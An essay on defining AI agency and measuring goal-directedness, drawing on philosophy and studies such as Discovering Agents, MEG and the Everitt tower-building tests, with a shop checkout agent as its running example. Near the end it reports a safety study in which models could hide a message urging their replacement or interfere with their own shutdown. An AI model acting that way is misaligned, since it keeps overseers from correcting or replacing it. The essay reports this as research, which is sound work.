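An agent that times "buy now" visits because its last run missed them has changed its behavior in response to a result. Many engineers and philosophers think this kind of change is what makes something an agent, and call a program that only carries out orders a tool. Existing definitions of an agent only partly support this view.

### What the definitions include

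There is no universally accepted definition of an AI agent, as Darous (2026) notes in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) reviews existing definitions for recurring features. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, all 18 sources in the review mention objectives and outputs (usually actions, in an agent's case). Only four mention data and input. The review describes autonomy as prevalent but adaptiveness only as frequent, so some definitions don't require an agent's behaviour to change.

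The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools to achieve goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. But adapting to inputs is a weaker requirement than adapting to results. A translation program gives a different output for every sentence, but it would translate the next one the same way even if nobody had understood the last.

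According to PPC Land, the review also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategically. A thermostat works without help but can't reason about goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from acting on outcomes. If the shop owner had to approve every edit, her agent would have little autonomy, but its proposals would still depend on the timings. A workflow that compresses pictures every night has plenty of autonomy, but it runs the same way whether or not the page gets faster.

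The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that can break down tasks, delegate them and work for long periods with little supervision. In *Mind the Gap*, a critique of eleven official and academic frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject a similar distinction by the European Data Protection Supervisor. They argue that a single system with tools and a goal is already agentic, and that coordination is an advanced feature of some agentic systems. They have a good case, because a fixed workflow can pass subtasks between five models without any result changing what happens next. A single agent with a timing script, by contrast, can find a slow delivery server and change its plan.

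Osmond and Jego also object to treating autonomy as a scale. They argue that it comes from a change of structure, from a single reply to a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. A huge model that only writes text has no agency, they say, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is "highly agentic". But the word "highly" suggests that there are degrees. Under their definition, drawn from six developers' documents, an agent adapts its behaviour "based on human feedback". That leaves out an agent that drops a useless change after reading a timing result, without human comment.

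The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines an agent in computing much more broadly, as any software or system that can carry out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and automation, such as automatic stock ordering. A program that orders 50 T-shirts every Monday, regardless of how many are in the stockroom, would qualify.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) distinguishes agents from ordinary programs by defining an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program isn't an agent, because this month's payments don't normally affect what it reads next month. A thermostat is an agent, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures.

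More recent work often treats agency as a set of features that a system can have to different degrees. Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), list four:

- how far the system can reach a goal without a specification of the method;
- how directly it affects the world;
- how far its designers built or trained it to pursue an objective;
- how far ahead it plans.

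Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in work summarised by The Living Library, build "agentic profiles" from autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* (2025) places systems on a spectrum and includes responsiveness to change among the factors. Responding to outcomes is at most one feature among several in these lists, so anyone who gives it a special place needs to argue for it.

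### The argument and what it proves

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's goals explain its behaviour.
2. A goal explains behaviour only if the behaviour would change when it stopped serving the goal.
3. A system that merely executes instructions would not change its behaviour in that case.

Suppose the agent stores delivery dates to make the page faster. It would stop if storing them turned out to slow the page down, but a script that stores them because its twelfth line is a command to do so would continue.

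From the first two premises it follows that every agent is sensitive to outcomes. With the third, it also follows that a system that merely executes instructions isn't an agent. But it doesn't follow that everything sensitive to outcomes is an agent. Anyone who wants to pick out agents by their sensitivity needs a fourth premise:

4. If behaviour depends on an outcome in this way, a goal explains it.

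People often assume this premise without stating it, and the objection about thermostats is aimed at it.

### Romeo, iron filings and torpedoes

William James gave an early version of the argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, but Romeo finds a way over or round a wall. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only by accident, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path without limit to reach it.

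James took this as a sign of a mind. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow applied the idea to machines. A gun can serve somebody's purpose but has no mechanism for correcting its shot, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking device steers by signals from the ship it is chasing. The three called this correction negative feedback and held that all purposeful behaviour requires it. They also distinguished simple feedback from prediction, as when a cat runs to where a mouse will be rather than where it is.

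The philosopher Israel Scheffler later objected that a cat can crouch in front of a hole with no mouse in it, and a mouse that isn't there can't send signals. It still seems right to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse. One way to keep the explanation is to ask whether the cat would learn to wait elsewhere if waiting at holes never led to mice. If it would, then catching mice explains why it waits, even in front of an empty hole.

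### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of question into a formal test, in which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

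Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because of some ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right.

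In the example, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects its reward, which is whether it gets the cheese. Each of these three variables has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on what comes before it. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the slipperiness *p* for the position, and the location of the cheese, *q*, for the reward. An experimenter changes one mechanism, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule is different. If *q* drops to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to it. It will also switch if *q* stays at 0.9 and *p* drops to 0.25, because it then usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

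The full procedure works like this:

1. Hold all the mechanisms but two fixed, change one of those two, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Here, arrows run to the decision rule from both the ice and the cheese's location.
2. For each arrow, cut the effects that the variable at its start has on later variables, and repeat the experiment. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects to cut, so the response to the cheese's location remains.
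3. Cut the effects of the variable at the arrow's end. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, and it stops. Its earlier response was therefore for the sake of the consequences.
4. Call an arrow "terminal" if the response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. The variable at the end of a terminal arrow is a decision, and the variable at its start is what the decision is for.

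In the mouse example, only the arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule is terminal. The procedure therefore identifies one decision and one goal without those variables being labelled in advance. If terminal arrows connect several decisions to the same goal, the procedure assigns those decisions to one agent.

An experimenter could run a version of this test by changing the checkout page so that it no longer waits for delivery dates. If the agent stops working on the dates after it next times the page, it was speeding them up only to make the page fast. If it continues, either fast delivery dates are a separate goal or the agent hasn't noticed the change. The test can't distinguish these explanations unless the experimenter knows whether the agent has noticed. This is a serious problem with agents like those Engländer and colleagues studied, which overlooked a complete solution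 in their own working folder.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available policy in every situation and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any other. No language-model agent is that consistent, and nobody has that much control over a real website. The proof shows that the idea is precise and coherent, but a practical test must use far fewer interventions and tolerate much noisier behaviour.

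### The thermostat

A thermostat is the standard counterexample to the fourth premise. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If somebody opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer, so its behaviour depends on the outcome. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) includes a similar device, the self-regulating water clock of Ctesibius from the third century BC, in its history of artificial agents, though few people would say that a water clock has goals.

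Kenton and colleagues reply by supposing that the heater cools the room instead of heating it. An existing thermostat would respond to the cold by switching the heater on, which would make the room colder, so the thermostat would never switch it off. The thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't respond to a change in how its actions affect the temperature. If its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

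This reply rules out an ordinary thermostat, but an engineer could make one that passes the test by adding a cheap circuit. Suppose the thermostat reverses its rule whenever the room has got colder for ten minutes with the heater on. It now adapts when its actions have the opposite effect, as the test requires. If it still seems too simple to be an agent, that must be because it adapts to only one kind of change. It would fail if somebody moved its sensor into the next room, whereas Romeo could deal with a wall, a locked gate or a false address when trying to reach Juliet.

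### The digger wasp

The behaviour of a digger wasp raises a difficulty for the second premise. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known version of the story, this happened forty times in a row, although the repeated inspections no longer helped her to stock the burrow. So either the wasp isn't an agent, which seems implausible for an animal that hunts crickets, or a goal can explain behaviour that continues after it stops serving that goal.

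But the wasp does respond to some changes. She fetches the cricket every time, wherever it has gone, though she doesn't respond to the fact that another inspection is pointless. The best explanation is that the goal of stocking the burrow guides the fetching, while the inspection is a fixed routine that evolution shaped for normal conditions. The forty repetitions are also an extreme case. In the original nineteenth-century experiments, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found other wasps that soon gave up the inspection and dragged the cricket straight in. The philosopher Fred Keijzer showed in 2013 that later writers had often left this out.

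The second premise therefore needs a small correction. A goal explains behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would change, across a range of cases, if it stopped serving the goal. An agent that runs the same failing command all night is like the wasp. It may have had a goal when it chose the command, but that goal doesn't explain why it runs the command a fortieth time.

### A table with all the answers

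In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it talked. A program could similarly look up its actions in a table that covers every possible history of the work on the checkout page. It would respond to each timing exactly as the agent does, so by the fourth premise it would be an agent too.

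One reply is that whoever filled in the table had to know which actions would help after each result, and would have written different entries for a different page. As with the thermostat, the sensitivity belongs to the table and the process that made it, taken together.

The responses in Block's table are fixed in advance, but so are those of a language model with frozen weights, so rejecting the table on that ground would disqualify all such agents in use today. The important difference is how the table and the model handle cases that nobody has listed. If a task has ten steps and each can produce 100 different observations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories. Nobody could write a table that long, and a shorter one would have no response to some histories. A model can often respond sensibly to an error message that no one has seen before. Block's example is a good reason not to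 equate outcome-sensitive behaviour with intelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt the test for systems that somebody could actually build.

### Obedience as a goal

Obeying can itself be a goal, which complicates the third premise's contrast between agents and systems that execute instructions. A conscientious assistant who mishears an order asks for it again, and looks for another way to carry it out if the usual one is blocked. The assistant's behaviour depends on whether the order has been carried out, which is an outcome.

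Changing a system's tools can show whether it is obeying an instruction or merely executing steps. Suppose someone renames the program that compresses a page's scripts. A fixed script calls the old name, gets an error and stops. An agent given the same instruction looks for the new name and compresses the scripts, which shows that it is sensitive to whether it has complied. But it may not try anything else if compressing them doesn't make the page faster, in which case it is pursuing compliance rather than a fast page.

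The third premise holds, but mostly because of the word "merely", since a system that merely executes instructions by definition doesn't adjust its behaviour in order to comply. A system is sensitive to particular outcomes, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is sensitive to outcomes in general. The wording of a request doesn't reveal which outcomes a system is sensitive to, so what the system adapts to is better evidence of its goal. A later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a language model that adapts its answers to the user's political views. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward, even if the user asked only for information.

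### Adaptation before the agent is in use

Kenton and colleagues also apply their reasoning about the thermostat to reinforcement learning. If the world changes after training, a frozen policy generally won't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. The training process does count as one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. This conflicts with the view that Codex is an agent and its training run is a procedure.

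For language-model agents, though, the answer depends on what counts as one trial. The mouse adapts its decision rule between trials. If each attempt to speed up the checkout page is a trial, the agent is like the mouse, because after four failed attempts with pictures it chooses its fifth differently, although its weights are the same. If the whole run is one trial, the decision rule is the frozen model, and nothing in the run can alter it.

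The owner wants to know whether the system will respond when something doesn't work, so she has good reason to count each attempt. A researcher who wants to know where the system's goals came from has to include the training. Kenton and colleagues point out that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### Goals as predictions and goals inside the system

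The first premise leaves open what it means for a system to have a goal. Daniel Dennett answers with the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The stance works well for a chess computer, which we can predict will probably defend its queen. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we could already predict from its weight. Dennett holds that a system has goals if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it has them.

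On this view, sensitivity to outcomes matters because it makes the intentional stance useful. Romeo's desire makes his destination easy to predict, even though his route is hard to predict from physics. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an elaboration of the intentional stance or as an alternative to it. They are more critical of a related proposal by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which counts a system as an agent if an objective describes its behaviour more briefly. A single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so an objective can't shorten it. The proposal also considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

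Other writers look for evidence inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because people optimized its design and the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Richard Ngo (2020) describes goal-directed systems in terms of self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their consequences), scale, coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues say Ngo's account describes agency in a much stronger sense than theirs.

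The best argument for looking inside a system is that two systems can pass all the same tests and still behave differently in an untested situation. One may represent the goal of making a page fast, while the other has learned many habits that usually make pages fast. Evidence about their internals would then help predict what each does on an unfamiliar page. But requiring an explicit internal goal is too strict as a definition of agency. No one has found an explicit objective function in a human brain, and people were sure that other people had goals long before they knew about neurons.

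Behaviour can also reveal something about a system's internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues cite a result that an agent needs a causal model, which represents what causes what, to adapt. A system that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must therefore have learned a good deal about what its actions cause, but this is not the same as representing a goal.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a position between these two. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, he argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons in a stronger sense. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and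 acting for reasons. The shop's agent might do well on goal-directedness and badly on long-term planning, and Dung's account doesn't require deciding whether it is "really" an agent.

### Whether agents must revise their own goals

The OECD's description of agency includes forming goals independently. Some people go further and say a real agent must be able to revise its goals. MacDermott and colleagues note that some see preferences about one's own preferences as a hallmark of agency, and suggest modelling them by adding mechanisms for the model's existing mechanisms.

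Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is a well-known source for the idea that agency requires revising one's goals, but Frankfurt was asking what makes something a person. He distinguished someone who wants to be rid of a desire, such as an unwilling addict, from a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is. He counted young children and all non-human animals as wantons, and wantons still act and pursue what they want. If revising one's goals were necessary for agency, a dog looking for its ball wouldn't be an agent.

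Revising a goal because of an outcome also raises a problem. Suppose the agent gives up the 400 ms target after learning that customers leave for a different reason. It must have judged the target by something else, such as keeping customers. The target was therefore a means, and giving it up was like dropping any failed subtask. If the agent then revises the aim of keeping customers, it needs a further standard to judge that aim by. Eventually it either reaches a goal it doesn't revise or changes a goal for no reason, and a change for no reason looks more like a malfunction than a higher form of agency.

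The shop's agent constantly revises its subgoals but leaves the owner's goal alone. It doesn't need to be able to question its goals to count as an agent in this sense, though that ability may still matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a system is morally responsible.

### A necessary condition that comes in degrees

Sensitivity to outcomes is plausibly necessary for goal-directed agency. None of the objections gives a clear example of a system that has a goal but would behave the same way whatever its actions led to. The wasp comes closest, but even it responds to a missing cricket. The condition has to allow for ignorance, because no agent can respond to a change it cannot detect.

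It isn't sufficient, unless the word "agent" is to cover some very simple things. The improved thermostat passes at least one version of the test, and so does a species that grows warmer fur over thousands of years as the climate cools. The systems in these examples differ mainly in how much they can adapt to:

| System | Responds to its surroundings | Responds when its usual action stops working |
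|---|---|---|
| Script with five fixed commands | No | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No |
| Thermostat that can reverse its rule | Yes | In one kind of case |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Sometimes |
| Agent working on the checkout page | Yes | Often, if it notices |

MacDermott and colleagues describe four ways adaptation can vary: its speed, its effectiveness, the range of environmental changes the system can cope with, and the range of goals it can take on. They add other dimensions of agency, including the number of options a system has and how consistently it pursues one goal. They rank a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is more consistent than a human but has far fewer options. Some pairs of systems have no overall order because each system ranks higher on different dimensions.

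Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, because we must first choose what counts as the system, its actions and its goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk round his garden.

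Whether something counts as an agent depends on the choice of frame, but once the frame is fixed, people can't choose the answer. Speed works the same way. If a driver and a police officer agree to measure speed relative to the road, the driver can't choose how fast the car was going. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a rock in a pipe isn't an agent on its own, but a plumber who picks rocks to fit pipes is, and so is the plumber together with the rock.

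### When an orchestrator and its subagents share the work

When several programs work as a team, where to draw the boundary of an agent becomes a practical question. Kenton and colleagues discuss a pair of programs that is common in reinforcement learning. A "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it adapts only when those predictions change.

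Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents with different goals when the model of the system includes all the variables. When the model includes only the actions, the state of the world and the reward, it finds a single agent that pursues the reward. Both descriptions are accurate, at different levels of detail. A safety analyst who treated the critic as the only agent, and accurate prediction as its only goal, would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when the two parts together clearly are.

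The team working on the checkout page is similar. The orchestrator's goal is a page that loads within 400 ms, and a subagent's brief is to get the delivery dates within 100 ms. If a redesign lets the page load before the dates arrive, the orchestrator sees this in the next timing and drops the subtask. A subagent that knows only its brief keeps trying to get the dates within 100 ms. It is an agent with respect to the dates, but only the orchestrator, or the team as a whole, is an agent with respect to the page.

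Kenton and colleagues' method has trouble telling subagents apart if the orchestrator gives each one the owner's full objective. When they applied it to a human and a robot that share a goal, it assigned all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error to fix in later work. Sharing a goal doesn't make subagents a single agent in practice, since two subagents working to make a page load fast can still overwrite each other's files.

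A team of agents can have less agency than its members, or more. In a fixed workflow, a capable agent may do the work at every stage and respond well to its own results, but nothing in the system would change the order of the stages if the final product were useless. In other teams, each subagent only runs an exact command, as some did in Moonshot's video game example. If the orchestrator chooses the next command based on the last result, the team responds to outcomes even though most of its members don't.

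In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give another reason not to treat a group's decisions as the sum of its members' decisions. Suppose three agents review the new checkout page, which can be released only if it is both fast enough and safe.

| Reviewer | Fast enough? | Safe? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

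Each reviewer is consistent, but most think the page is fast enough, most think it is safe, and most think it shouldn't be released. To act consistently, the team needs a procedure, such as voting on speed and safety and deriving the decision from the results. With that procedure, the team releases the page even though two of the three reviewers were against it.

The rule for combining the reviewers' votes may be a few lines of code in the harness that no agent can alter. If customers complain after the release, every reviewer can become more careful. But if the fault is in the rule, the team will keep making the same mistake until a person or an agent has both the evidence and the permission to change it.

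## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

Sensitivity to outcomes comes in degrees, so we have to measure it to know how far an agent pursues a goal. Success rate alone is not enough, because it depends on ability and luck as well as effort. A capable agent may compress the checkout page's scripts and stop, though it could have found the slow delivery server, while a weak agent may try twelve sensible fixes without getting any to work.

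A single run is even less informative. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 combinations of model and task in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under identical conditions. Ability can't explain these mixed results, because the model and the task stayed the same within each combination.

### Changing what an action leads to

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, which may press a lever because they want the food it delivers or out of habit. To find out which, experimenters make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill, and then see whether the rat still presses. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces these experiments to Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Rats with moderate training tend to press less, while rats with extensive training often keep pressing. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes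 a second version, in which the experimenter changes the link between the action and its outcome.

The second version suits software agents, because the experimenter can leave the instruction alone. Suppose she builds two copies of the shop's website. Both take 900 ms to load the checkout page, but copy A waits for the delivery server and copy B for oversized pictures. She gives two agents the same prompt and tools, runs them many times on each copy, and records which part they work on. The figures are invented:

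| | Works on delivery code in copy A | Works on delivery code in copy B | Fixes the page, both copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Agent Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Agent Y succeeds more often because it is skilled and the delivery code is the right target half the time, but it works on the delivery code whether or not that helps. Agent X chooses the right part in 90% of runs but fails at most of the repairs. Only agent X's choice depends on what would make the page faster, which is the kind of dependence Kenton and colleagues' criterion requires.

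The timing script has to show which parts take the most time, because the agents can't respond to a difference they can't detect. The experimenter also needs a third copy with an irrelevant change, such as a new name for the delivery firm, to measure how much the agents' choices vary when nothing relevant has changed.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran tests of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated situations where a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the situations independently, including whether the misbehaviour would achieve its intended outcome, and collected over 600,000 samples.

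If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may be protecting itself, or the scenario may simply provoke odd behaviour. The rate of interference in that scenario alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing it with the rate when the threat is removed and everything else stays the same helps to separate the two explanations.

Six of the features, such as a threat to the model, affected whether misbehaviour made strategic sense, while the other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, did not. The two groups explained behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. Three of those four features are instructions, and none of the four is about whether the action would work. In these situations, the models' behaviour depended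 a great deal on what the prompt told them to do, and there is less sign that they were weighing results.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea that goals predict behaviour into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming it pursues a particular goal, compared with guessing at random:

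MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ], summed over all decisions.

- *U* is the candidate goal, a function that gives each outcome a value.
- π is the system's actual policy, and E is the average over the behaviour it produces.
- *d* is the option the system chose, *x* is what it had observed, and *n* is the number of options it had.
- π′ is an imaginary agent that achieves some particular average value of *U* and is otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness.
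- log π′(*d* | *x*) is higher the more probability the imaginary agent gave to the choice the system really made, and log(1/*n*) is the score for a random guess.

The maximum runs over imaginary agents of every level of competence, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to score above zero. For a single decision, an imaginary agent π′ chooses each option with probability proportional to *e*^(β × the option's expected value). With β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best option.

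Suppose copies A and B of the shop come up equally often, and an agent can work on either the delivery code or the pictures. *U* is +1 if the page becomes fast and −1 if it doesn't, and working on the right part always succeeds. The agent chooses the right part 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts this best has β = ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log probability of its predictions is

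0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. An agent that always chose the right part would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues get the same figures for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time.

An agent that always works on the delivery code scores 0, even though it fixes the page in half its runs. But it would have scored 0.69 if the tester had used only copy A. A high score is therefore informative only if the tester includes situations where an agent following a habit would act differently from one pursuing the goal. An agent that always chose the wrong part would also score 0.69, because choosing the wrong part every time takes as much information as choosing the right one every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could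 mark such cases.

The tester has to supply the candidate goal. A more general version of the test searches a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts what the system does, but the search can miss that goal, so the result is only a lower bound on the system's goal-directedness. Like an objective, a candidate goal also has to leave out the system's own acts, or any system that behaves consistently would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

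Easy goals produce low scores. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because more ways of moving would reach the area by accident. The measure also needs an environment in which the tester can run different policies, so a tester couldn't calculate it from a log of the shop agent's work alone. MacDermott and colleagues have tried it only on small grids.

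Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a goal can always be more or less specific. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, since each shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. This is a real difficulty, but a tester can often distinguish two candidate goals by creating a situation where they require different actions. To find out whether the shop's agent wants a page that loads in under 400 ms or the fastest possible page, she can let it reach 390 ms early and see whether it stops.

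Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice each choose a route partly by predicting the other's, it quickly becomes impractical to calculate what a goal-directed mouse would do. An orchestrator and its subagents also respond to one another, so a tester may have to treat the team as one system.

### Comparing the whole task with its parts

An agent that tries hard but can't work out why the page is slow will score close to zero on MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for confusing ability with goal-directedness in this way. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for the goal it was given:

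*GD* = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

The achievable result is what the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as it can scores 1, even if its best is poor. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

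To estimate the result a model could achieve, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In their simulated world, blocks are 5 to 10 cm high and every measurement has a random error of about 10%, but a model may measure as often as it likes. In the separate test, a model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated a builder who makes errors of the same size as the model's and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

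Measuring each block nine times instead of once reduces the chance that an 8 cm block will seem taller than a 9 cm one from about 20% to less than 1%.

There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
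| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong and irrelevant text appears |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using theirs. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built using the single measurements.

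Longer contexts didn't explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also ranked similarly on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling, though the Gemini models were an exception. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

The researchers also added encouragement or discouragement to the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But the encouraged model still fell well short of what its abilities allowed, so a lack of encouragement explains only part of the gap.

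The score is accurate only if the separate tests bring out the model's full ability. If a model is careless there too, the estimate of what it could achieve is too low and its goal-directedness looks too high. A model may also score low for reasons other than low motivation. It may not realise how much a few more measurements would help, or its training may have taught it to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but couldn't test them systematically, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current agents would do.

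The gap matters for decomposition because people often judge a plan by whether the agent can do each part. Suppose the shop's agent times 200 visits when that is its only job, but only 20 when timing is the first step of a repair. With 20 visits, the slowest 5% is a single visit. Accumulated errors don't explain such a gap, because Everitt and colleagues' simulation already includes the errors a model makes on each part. An orchestrator might narrow the gap by giving the timing to a subagent with nothing else to do, or by putting the number 200 in the brief, but Everitt and colleagues didn't test either approach.

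*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, finds the same pattern more widely. Agents that make most of their tool calls correctly, or meet most of a plan's individual requirements, often fail the whole task. A whole task also includes work that isn't part of any subtask. *JarvisGUI* (2026) tested agents on tasks that span several devices. Some failures came from the single-device subtasks, but others came from moving files between devices or losing information between subtasks. The researchers declined to name deeper causes because different errors can produce the same actions. An agent that switches devices before an upload finishes may have forgotten the target path, clicked the wrong button or misread the screen.

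### Looking for goals inside the network

Evidence from inside a model might help distinguish causes of its behaviour that can't be told apart by observing its actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time across a grid to a goal square.

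When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Collecting the key therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

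The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read information from the numbers a model computes internally, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The maps were blurred but usually put the goal within two squares of its real position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

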